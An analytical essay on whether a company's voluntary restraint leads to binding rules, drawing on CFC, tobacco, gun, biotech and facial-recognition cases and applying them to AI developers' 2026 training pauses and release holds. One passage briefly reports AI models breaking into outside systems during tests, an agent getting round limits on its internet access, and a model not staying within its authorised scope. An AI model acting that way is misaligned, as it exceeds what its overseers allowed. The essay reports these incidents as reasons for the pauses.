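Johnson Wax removed CFCs from its sprays in Europe too, but most European countries didn't ban them. Sweden and Norway did, while the European Community settled for a 30% cut from the 1976 level and a cap on production capacity. Competitors in most of Europe could legally keep filling cans with CFCs for more than a decade. They also had the replacement, since the sprays that European firms exported to the United States after 1978 contained no CFCs. In 1987, spray cans for cosmetics and household use still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, according to Andersen and colleagues. A replacement is therefore not sufficient to turn a firm's self-restraint into regulation.

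The most likely reason is that nobody in Europe had to choose. Producers there had kept their aerosol trade with their governments' support, and consumers outside Scandinavia and the Netherlands resisted less than Americans did. A replacement makes a rule easier to adopt, but there still has to be demand for the rule.

The three main suppliers of decaBDE, a later flame retardant, agreed in December 2009 to end American sales by the end of 2013, and they had similar chemicals to sell instead. The EPA didn't ban decaBDE until January 2021, after Congress had rewritten the chemical safety law in 2016 and ordered the agency to act on substances of that kind.

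3M's exit shows that restraint can achieve little when a competitor is ready to step in. DuPont had been buying PFOA, a related chemical, from 3M to make Teflon. When 3M stopped producing it, DuPont opened its own PFOA plant in North Carolina in 2002. Chinese firms also increased their output of PFOS after 3M left the market. Both moves were legal at the time.

A replacement can even reduce the pressure for binding rules. In 1988 American makers of foam food packaging, under attack from environmental groups and schoolchildren, agreed with the EPA to stop using CFCs within a year. About a third of such foam contained them, according to *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination*, drawn from EPA material. The agency secured quick approval of HCFC-22 as the substitute, and the environmental groups ended their campaign in return. A federal ban on making packaging foam with CFCs came only in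 the 1990s, when the industry no longer needed them. By then Congress had also scheduled HCFC-22 for phase-out.

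## Has restraint without a replacement ever led to binding rules?

Refuting the claim that a firm needs a replacement product would take a case where a firm with nothing else to sell restrained itself and binding rules followed. Five cases come closest. The cigarette company Liggett broke with its industry in the 1990s, cigarette makers offered in 1969 to leave television, biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, the gun maker Smith & Wesson made a deal with the US government in 2000, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of facial recognition in 2020. In most of these cases, some kind of enforceable limit followed. But each time, something other than a new product made the restraint bearable, and no firm set out to give up its main source of income.

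### Protection from lawsuits

By the mid-1990s several American states were suing the cigarette industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. The Liggett Group, the smallest of the five leading makers, was running out of money. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, thought that losing to a single state would bankrupt it, so he settled with five states in March 1996, according to Frontline's *1996*. Liggett promised $5 million over ten years and up to 7.5% of its pretax profit for as long as 25 years. It also accepted some advertising limits that the Food and Drug Administration had proposed for the whole industry. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that it gave up cartoon characters, billboards within 1,000 feet of schools and free promotional clothing.

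In March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 states. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and promised to hand over internal documents, let its employees testify against its rivals, and pay the states a quarter of its pretax profit for 25 years. Based on its 1996 results, it would have owed nothing, because it had lost $14.6 million. The New York Times (1997) pointed out that the company remained free to make and sell cigarettes, and LeBow said the deal protected it from "virtually all smoking-related claims".

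So Liggett gave up its place in the industry's common defence, but no sales. That place had some value, since Philip Morris had been paying part of Liggett's legal fees, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tobacco Firm Settles Suits, Clears the Air*. In the terms used earlier, expected damages had pushed O, the profit from carrying on as before, below zero, and the settlement brought it back up. LeBow may even have been able to use the settlement to attract a merger partner. According to a 1996 filing by Liggett's parent company, now called Vector Group, the first settlement would also cover a partner with up to 30% of the market. LeBow was then trying to get his own nominees elected to the board of RJR Nabisco, which owned a much larger cigarette maker.

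In June 1997 the big tobacco companies agreed to a national settlement worth $368.5 billion, but Congress never passed the law needed to put it into effect. In November 1998 the four largest makers signed a different agreement with 46 states, accepting yearly payments and limits on marketing, including bans on cartoons and most billboards. This agreement is a contract, so it doesn't strictly meet the definition of a binding rule. I still count it as a partial example because courts can enforce it and states also passed laws that raised costs for companies that hadn't signed.

 

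Sources disagree on how much credit Liggett deserves. The reference publisher EBSCO writes that its first deal led the larger companies to negotiate. Legal and tobacco experts told The New York Times in 1997 that they expected no major effect, partly because many damaging documents had already come out. The four rivals, who held 98% of the market, thought Liggett's papers were worth fighting over, since they went to court at once to block their release. Liggett probably sped up a settlement that the states' lawsuits were already forcing, more by supplying evidence than by setting an example when it gave up cartoons.

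Liggett also benefited from the 1998 agreement. It pays nothing unless its market share exceeds about 1.65%, and Vector Group's *Form 10-K* for 2014 claims that this gives it a "sustainable cost advantage". The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* explains that any small maker that joined within 90 days got similar terms, so the exemption wasn't a reward for breaking ranks. But it fits Kennard's point that a firm can gain from a rule that costs its rivals more, and Liggett gained without needing a new product.

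Smith & Wesson, the largest American gun maker, tried a similar bargain in 2000. Dozens of cities had modelled lawsuits on the states' tobacco cases, and the company faced more than 30 of these suits, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history critical of the gun industry. The federal housing department was threatening another on behalf of 3,191 public housing authorities. On 17 March Smith & Wesson agreed to fit locks to its guns, develop within 36 months a gun that only its authorised user could fire, and make its dealers follow a code of conduct. In return, fifteen cities agreed to drop their suits. The company said it would have gone out of business if the suits had continued, according to Kopel's hostile commentary, *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* (2000).

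The agreement let the company keep selling guns, but its customers turned against the company. Quartz's *Smith and Wesson was a leader in gun safety* reproduces a message that gun owners passed around online, calling for a boycott so complete that no company would be left to keep the deal. Sales fell by nearly 40% within a year. The chief executive lost his job, and in 2001 the British owner sold the business for $15 million, after buying it for more than $100 million in 1987.

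No law or regulation extended the terms to other gun makers. Glock considered signing and then refused. Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary who negotiated the deal, later wrote that the other manufacturers waited because they expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and give them immunity. Bush won, and his administration never enforced the agreement. In October 2005 he signed a law that shields gun makers from most such suits. Thirteen states had already blocked cities from suing by 2000, so the law wasn't a reaction to Smith & Wesson's deal.

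Both companies accepted limits in return for legal protection, and neither had a replacement product. Their outcomes differed mostly because their rivals had different expectations. The big cigarette companies faced more lawsuits every year, with their own documents used against them in court, while the gun makers expected the lawsuits to end after the 2000 election. Smith & Wesson's failure is therefore weak evidence that a replacement is necessary, because having a safer gun on sale in 2000 wouldn't have changed the election result.

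### A ban that saved money

In 1967 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give time to anti-smoking messages. *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979) reports that from 1968 to 1970 these messages received about $50 million worth of airtime a year, and cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year. Doron argues that commercials mostly moved smokers from one brand to another. A company that stopped advertising on its own would lose customers to its competitors, but as long as they all advertised, the anti-smoking messages kept shrinking the market.

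A ban would let all the companies stop advertising at once. In 1968 the stockbrokers Smith, Barney estimated that one would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and over 60% at Liggett and Lorillard. If a company earned 10 with everyone advertising (O), it could expect between 12.5 and 16 under a ban (R), and less than 10 if it stopped alone (S). A firm whose replacement sells only once the old product is illegal ranks these outcomes in the same order. The saved costs and the end of the anti-smoking messages gave the cigarette companies the reason to prefer a ban that a replacement gives such a firm.

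On 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the industry would end broadcast advertising by September 1970, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* records. He spoke for all nine American manufacturers, according to Time's *Tobacco*. The offer depended on an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who agree not to advertise may be colluding illegally. Congress instead passed a ban, which the president signed on 1 April 1970 and which took effect in January 1971.

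This rule bound the whole industry, with penalties, when nobody had a new product, but it didn't follow from restraint. The companies made a conditional offer to stop advertising and kept advertising until the law stopped them. They also gave up no cigarette sales, and moved part of their advertising to newspapers and magazines.

The offer didn't start the process either. Earlier in 1969 the FCC had voted 6 to 1 to propose its own ban, as Time's *The Rising Battle Over Cigarette Advertising* reported. The offer may still have decided the outcome in Congress, where the anti-cigarette bloc in the House never had more than forty members by Doron's count. It also helped the companies get a milder package, in which Congress delayed the Federal Trade Commission's plan to require health warnings in advertisements and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly. Judge J. Skelly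 Wright described these terms in his dissent from *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruling that upheld the ban.

Wright estimated that the companies could save about $250 million, but their total advertising spending fell by only $80 million in 1971 because they bought more space in print. He also blamed the ban for a rise in smoking, but he dated the end of the commercials to January 1970, a year too early. He therefore counted the rise from 528.9 billion cigarettes in 1969 to 536.4 billion in 1970 as an effect of the ban, even though the commercials and the anti-smoking messages were both still on the air in 1970. Doron, who avoided this mistake, found that sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, although part of that growth reflects a growing population.

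Later research supports the idea that the cigarette companies had been competing for each other's customers. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were much more likely to stay with the same brand after the ban. It is less clear whether shareholders gained. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) re-examined the ban's effect on share prices, and its results conflict with those of an earlier study.

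### A pause with an end date

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the conference's report into guidelines.

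At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH paid for, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains. Other federal agencies later required the scientists they funded to follow them. A university laboratory that broke the guidelines risked its grants, but a company working with its own money could legally ignore the guidelines. In July 1976 two senators, Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy, urged President Ford to make sure every sector followed them. Congress debated the matter for several years without passing a law.

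Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a binding ordinance. At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT paused experiments at the second-highest level of containment while a board of citizens studied the risks. In February 1977 the council allowed the work to resume under standards that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. The scientists' moratorium had led to the NIH guidelines, which supplied most of the ordinance's content. Without the moratorium, the council might still have acted on its fear of the new laboratory, but it would have had no ready-made rules to adopt.

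Recombinant DNA comes closest to a counterexample. The scientists stopped first, had nothing to sell instead, and brought about enforceable limits on others. But they weren't firms. They had no product on the market, and they could draw their salaries and do other experiments while they waited. They also knew a conference would review the pause, which it did after seven months. NIH could then put the results into its grant conditions without waiting for Congress. A company that stops its main business loses its income, and there is usually no single funder with power over all its competitors.

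### A business too small to miss

In June 2020, during US protests over police violence, three technology companies limited police use of facial recognition within days of each other. IBM told Congress it would no longer offer the technology. Amazon paused police use of its system for one year to give Congress time to write rules, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Microsoft's president said the company wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law existed, Vanian (2020) reports in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*.

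Microsoft and IBM didn't need a replacement for facial recognition because they gave up very little business when they backed away from it. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Back Away From Facial Recognition Amid Bias Concerns* reported that Microsoft hadn't sold the technology to any police department. IBM's business in it was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*.

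Congress passed no law during Amazon's one-year pause, and Amazon extended it. Cities, states and the European Union did restrict facial recognition, but nothing suggests that the companies' pledges caused any of these rules. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts counted nearly 20 municipal bans on government use and a handful of state laws that strictly limit police use. But San Francisco had passed its ban in 2019, and Boston was about to pass one when the companies made their announcements, so Crockford describes Amazon and Microsoft as playing catch-up. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. The European Commission had opened that debate in February 2020, four months before the American pledges.

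The wording of the pledges also gave the companies a reason to want a weak law. A company that has promised not to sell to the police until a law exists can resume sales by getting any law passed, even a permissive one. NBC News' *Big Tech juggles ethical pledges on facial recognition with corporate interests* reported that a Microsoft employee had written a Washington state law, signed that spring, which did little to restrict how the police could use the technology. Critics feared that Congress would copy it and override stricter local rules.

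### All the cases together

The table compares these five cases with the earlier ones. "No figure" means no reliable estimate of the income at stake was found.

| Who held back, and from what | Income at stake | Replacement and readiness | Binding rule | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson Wax, CFC sprays in the US (1975) | No figure; the switch saved money | Hydrocarbons, saleable at a profit | Ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | Restraint |
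| Johnson Wax, CFC sprays in Europe (1975) | No figure; it left some markets | Hydrocarbons, for most products | 30% cut in the European Community; bans in Sweden and Norway | Restraint, with no wider ban for over a decade |
| DuPont, CFCs (1988) | About 2% of revenue, over several years | Ready for foam; main refrigerant still in safety tests | Treaty cut, 1987; phase-out agreed, 1990 | Cut, then exit, then phase-out |
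| US foam-packaging makers, CFCs (1988) | No figure; packaging stayed on sale | HCFC-22, producible at scale | Federal ban, 1990s | Restraint |
| Chemours and Honeywell, HFCs | None; they kept selling | HFOs, ready for cars and some other uses | US supply cuts, 2020 | Lobbying, without restraint |
| Great Lakes, pentaBDE (2003) | No figure | Firemaster 550, on sale | California and EU bans, 2003; US rule, 2006 | State and EU bans, then exit, then US rule |
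| Three suppliers, decaBDE (2009) | No figure | Similar chemicals, on sale | US ban, 2021 | Restraint |
| 3M, PFOS (2000) | About 2% of sales | PFBS, unfinished; on sale by 2003 | US rules, 2002; treaty limits, 2009 | Restraint |
| Unilever and others, microbeads (2012) | No figure; face washes stayed on sale | Nut shells, salt and silica, on sale | Illinois ban, 2014; US ban, 2015 | Restraint |
| StarKist, tuna caught around dolphins (1990) | No figure; tuna stayed on sale | Tuna caught another way, on sale | US label standard, 1990; sales ban passed, 1992 | Labelling bill, then restraint, then laws |
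| Liggett, legal defence and some advertising (1996–97) | No sales; a share of profits, nil on 1996 results | None | Settlement with 46 states, 1998, and state laws behind it | FDA proposal, then restraint, then settlement |
| Cigarette makers, broadcast advertising (1969) | No sales; lower costs | None | US ban, in force 1971 | FCC proposal, then offer, then law |
| Biologists, recombinant DNA (1974) | No sales | None | NIH funding rules, 1976; Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Restraint |
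| Smith & Wesson, gun design and dealing (2000) | No sales under the deal; nearly 40% of sales lost afterwards | None; authorised-user gun only a prototype | None; liability shield, 2005 | Restraint |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition (2020) | Minimal at IBM, none at Microsoft, no figure for Amazon | None | City and state limits; EU limits, 2025 | Some city bans, then pledges, then other rules |

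The largest known share of income that any firm chose to risk is about 2%, at DuPont and 3M. Several other firms kept selling the same goods with one ingredient or supplier changed. Smith & Wesson lost far more, but to a boycott it hadn't planned on. So no firm in the table deliberately gave up its main business, with or without a replacement.

The other firms' records are therefore open to the same doubt as DuPont's, because they are just as consistent with the view that firms hold back when they have little to lose.

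### What so few cases can show

Under strict definitions, none of these cases refutes the claim that a replacement is necessary. The biologists who restricted recombinant DNA research weren't firms, the cigarette companies only made an offer before the broadcasting ban, and the result in Liggett was mainly a contract. But all three cases led to an enforceable limit without anyone having a new product to sell, so the claim survives only in a narrow form, about companies that stop selling something they depend on.

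Even if we reject them and count none of the five cases without a replacement as a success, we would have only weak evidence that success is impossible. If restraint without a replacement led to a binding rule one time in four, the chance of seeing no success in five independent cases would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If it did so one time in ten, the chance would be 59%.

The ten cases with a replacement also overlap, so they provide fewer than ten independent tests. Five concern CFCs or the chemicals that followed them, often with the same companies and regulators, and the same agency issued the American rules on pentaBDE and PFOS using the same legal process.

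A more serious problem with these cases is that historians and journalists write about restraint mostly when it has an effect. They rarely cover a company that drops a harmful product while its rivals keep selling it and no law follows.

Success rates drawn from histories can mislead if successes are written about more often than failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 firms hold back, 50 with a replacement and 50 without. Binding rules follow in 20 of the cases with a replacement (40%) and 10 of those without (20%). If histories cover 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, they will include 16 successes and 3 failures with a replacement, and 8 successes and 4 failures without. The success rates in those histories would be 84% and 67%. Restraint would look far more effective than it was, and having a replacement, which doubled the chance of a rule, would appear to raise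 it by only about a quarter.

People sometimes remember failures better than successes, though. They remember Smith & Wesson because the outcome was so bad, and gun-rights groups have every reason to keep retelling it as a warning to other manufacturers. Firms with no replacement and a lot to lose usually don't hold back at all, so there is no case to record. This could make restraint without a replacement look rarer and more hopeless than it would if more firms tried it.

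## What can an AI developer still sell while it holds back a model?

No frontier developer has deliberately given up its main business, and neither did the firms in the earlier cases. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and kept selling others. A developer can stop one part of its work and earn money from the rest, so the claim that a paused developer has nothing to sell applies only to a company that shuts down.

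### Four ways to hold back

A new model first learns general abilities from a huge body of data in pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. Further training then shapes its behaviour. Once the model is finished, developers can sell access to it and use it to help build the next one. They can interrupt this sequence at several points.

| Form of restraint | What the company stops | What it can still sell | When it loses income |
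|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Work on the next model | All its existing models | Months later, when the next model would have gone on sale |
| Release hold | General sale of a finished model | Existing models, and perhaps the new one to selected customers | At once |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build more capable ones | Everything, including the new model | Later, through slower research |
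| Full stop | Training and sales | Nothing | At once and for good |

A release hold is expensive because the company has already paid to train the model, whereas a training pause postpones both the expense and the income.

Anthropic adopted a waiting period in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The rule doesn't cover sales, but Anthropic gives up some research speed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The lost speed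 is probably small, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the newest one would give.

Anthropic would have nothing to sell only if it stopped selling AI entirely. It earns substantially all its revenue from AI tools and has no advertising business like Google's, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that the company had savings of about $132 billion at the end of June 2026 and earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. But since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers. Its savings and the $81 billion raised in its stock-market listing would cover about half of that.

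Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. On these figures, Anthropic couldn't then pay its suppliers unless they released it from its contracts or somebody else took over the chips.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back in 2026

In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The post is quoted on techtrenches.dev, the blog of a software developer critical of Anthropic. In April Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement.

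Holding back Mythos did no visible damage to Anthropic's revenue. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article on the company's shares. Anthropic had other models to sell, including Claude Opus 4.7, which customers had by May. The figures show that a developer can grow very fast while its strongest model is off the market, but not how much more Anthropic would have earned with Mythos on general sale.

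Later in the year, accidents led the companies to hold back. Four Anthropic models got into outside organisations' computer systems during badly configured security tests, and the company suspended some of those tests and its riskier training exercises, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime.

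On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. The company had begun selling two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement, and had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before it. Amodei wanted time to protect the next model's weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

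Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Counting the 14-day waiting period, the company was practising three of the four forms of restraint at once.

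### Did the delay cost Anthropic anything?

The critic at techtrenches.dev thinks Anthropic gave up nothing it could have sold, writing that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule." Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, and the November models followed on time.

That is true, but a delay in pretraining couldn't have affected sales that quarter, because training a frontier model takes weeks or months and testing comes after that. Any lost sales would come in 2027, when Anthropic may have to sell an older model against newer rivals for six weeks longer than planned. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the pause, and that Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it. The critic's complaint applies better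 to the publicity, which presented an uncertain future loss as a present sacrifice.

It is harder to say whether anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay. The critic points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. DuPont's 1975 pledge had the same weakness, because DuPont judged the evidence itself.

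The one piece of outside support is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed that the company delayed a new model's pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the critic believes Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. But readers have to rely on the company for the dates.

An outside check would be possible. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and evaluators with that kind of access could look at the records of which jobs ran on which chips. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Amodei proposes that evaluators could judge where capabilities research ends and safety research begins. The critic objects that Amodei doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing the records.

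Anthropic has described delay as a setback, but in different terms to different audiences. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and hurt revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that, apart from letting in evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

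The November announcement proved him partly wrong, since Anthropic did delay training on its own. But it adopted a 14-day waiting period while asking Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. It would accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

### What the share price can't show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value. This does not necessarily mean investors expected the delay to cost the company nothing.

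Too much else happened that day to attribute the rise in Anthropic's share price to any one cause. MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, investors had also heard that an encryption announcement was coming and were speculating about strong November sales. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese report on the rise, adds that several banks had begun covering the company with recommendations to buy, and suggests that Amodei's safety framework also reassured some investors.

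The order of events that morning helps a little to separate these causes. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), published about 15 minutes before Axios first reported on the essay, put the shares more than 3% up before the market opened. They opened about 5% up, so unless some traders had seen the essay early, it accounts for only about two points of the opening rise. The shares gained roughly ten more points during the day, while investors were considering the essay and index funds were preparing to buy.

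We also can't subtract a standard amount for the index purchases. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month, so the price probably reflected most of its cost before Amodei wrote about it. The rise on 30 November is therefore a nearly useless measure of what restraint costs.

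Investors couldn't easily have stopped the delay if they had disliked it. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and as a public benefit corporation the company must weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

### How fast an old model loses its value

A developer that pauses alone loses income as customers switch to better or cheaper products, and in AI this happens quickly. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures reported by TechCentral.ie.

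The price of a given level of performance falls even faster. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at the same quality dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, which is about 15% a month if the fall was steady. A developer that sold an unchanged model and matched the market price would need customers to use it about 17% more each month to keep its revenue steady. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks usage has been growing fast enough that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI. But a paused developer's share of that spending could shrink.

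Many customers who move to a new model would have stayed with the old one if the company hadn't offered a replacement. So the fact that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old isn't good evidence that old models are nearly worthless.

Data from Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different AI models, are more informative because customers there can switch easily. In August, open models handled more than half of the text on the platform, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem to have moved their bulk work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. A model that stayed the same would gradually move from the expensive work to the cheap work.

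Suppose a developer earning 100 a month pauses alone, and its income falls 5% each month as its rivals advance. It earns 95 in the first month, 90.25 in the second and 85.74 in the third. The total is about 271, just under a tenth less than the 300 it would have earned without the pause. Over a full year it earns about 873 instead of 1,200, and by the twelfth month its income is down to about 54.

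If every developer pauses, customers can't get anything much better elsewhere, though some will still drift to cheaper models. A developer that loses 1% a month gives up about 6 over three months and 75 over the year. That is less than a quarter of what it would lose by pausing alone, but the smaller loss depends entirely on its rivals pausing too.

The low rate for a joint pause is plausible partly because the followers would slow down too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy and steal. The slowdown would take time to appear, since followers could keep closing the existing gap for some months.

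The example is flawed because it measures the loss against a steady income. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, or about 13% a month. A developer growing at that rate from 100 a month would earn 386 over the next three months, so a pause that left it with 271 would cost it 115, or 30%. Some of the growth would continue during a pause because existing customers keep finding new uses for models they already have. Customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September, after allowing for those who left. Nobody has separated how much of that increase came from better models and how much from wider use.

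The third quarter of 2026 comes closest to a real test. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was struggling then, since customers disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Summer may have depressed demand, and growth was bound to slow as the company got bigger, so weaker models explain only part of the fall. Even so, Anthropic still sold much more than before, despite slipping against its rivals for a few months. A short pause would probably do similar damage, slowing growth without reducing income.

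The loss could become permanent if customers didn't return when the new model arrived. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by use, many of whom could cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year, so losing one or two would hurt more than a steady 5% monthly decline suggests.

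### Are existing models a replacement product?

Existing models count as replacement products, and they meet all four grades of readiness described earlier. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic had tested Opus 5.5, was running it at scale and was selling it to willing customers. It therefore had a readier replacement than DuPont had for car air conditioners in March 1988.

But an existing model loses value over time, whereas DuPont's refrigerants were gaining value. Opus 5.5 earns the most on the first day of a pause, and its earnings then decline at a rate that depends on the competition. A rule that bound rivals would slow the decline but wouldn't create a new source of profit. A paused AI developer can therefore at best keep most of what it already earns, while a ban could raise DuPont's profit above what it had earned from CFCs.

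A developer can therefore afford a pause of a few months by selling its existing models. Those sales don't give it DuPont's commercial reason to want a binding rule, although a developer that had already paused for other reasons would prefer its rivals to be paused too. They also don't help in a full stop, and they help little in a long pause that the developer undertakes alone.

Another limitation of existing models is that they may be harmful themselves, as HCFC-22 was. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. If the danger comes from models already on sale, a training pause would not reduce it.

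### Saved costs and safer models

A pause also postpones the cost of training, but Anthropic would save little because it must pay for much of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 55% of its revenue. Its minimum commitments are $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to The Indian Express. A further agreement with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, worth up to $120.5 billion, is more flexible because either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice after early 2027.

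However, a developer can use chips that aren't training a model to serve customers. During a pause, this freed computing power becomes a small replacement product, because the developer can sell more use of its existing models straight away, but only while customers want more than it can already supply. That is least likely late in a long pause, when its models are falling behind.

A joint pause could save developers more money. Some AI training probably works like cigarette commercials, with each developer spending billions to win back customers its rivals have just won. But new models also bring in new customers and new uses, which cigarette commercials mostly didn't, so a lasting joint pause would probably cost the industry more in lost growth than it saved on training.

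The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be a safer version of the model being held back. Anthropic is waiting for better misuse classifiers before it resumes general releases, so it expects to sell the same model with stronger protection. The classifiers will cost it some sales, part of that 5% to 7%, though the company expects the share to fall anyway as its enforcement improves. A developer could also sell a narrower system, such as one that writes software but refuses advanced work on breaking into computers. Many business customers would hardly notice the difference, but security firms would, as would anyone who pays for the most general model available because they don't know in advance what they will need.

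Amodei expects safety to attract recruits as well as sales. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own account and he gives no figures, but it is believable because skilled staff are scarce.

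Customers have more reason to pay for some kinds of AI safety than drivers did for a safer refrigerant. A company that lets an AI agent work on its systems suffers if the agent exceeds its instructions, so a developer with a more obedient model could charge extra for it without any law. The same customer has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to design a weapon, or for protecting the weights from theft, which was one of Anthropic's two reasons for the delay.

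## Can restraint by AI developers become law without a replacement product?

Customers rarely pay extra for safeguards that protect strangers, so developers will maintain them only by choice or if a law requires it. Whether voluntary restraint could lead to such a law depends partly on how closely AI resembles CFCs, and several people have argued that the two differ in the ways that matter.

### Why AI might be a different kind of case

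The forum participant who disagreed with Dlal about the ozone treaty thought ozone was easy to fix partly because other chemicals could replace CFCs. A refrigerator needs a fluid with the right boiling point, and several fluids have one. But a frontier developer's customers are buying general ability, which is itself dangerous because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank can also find it for a thief.

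The money is different too. CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic lives almost entirely on its models.

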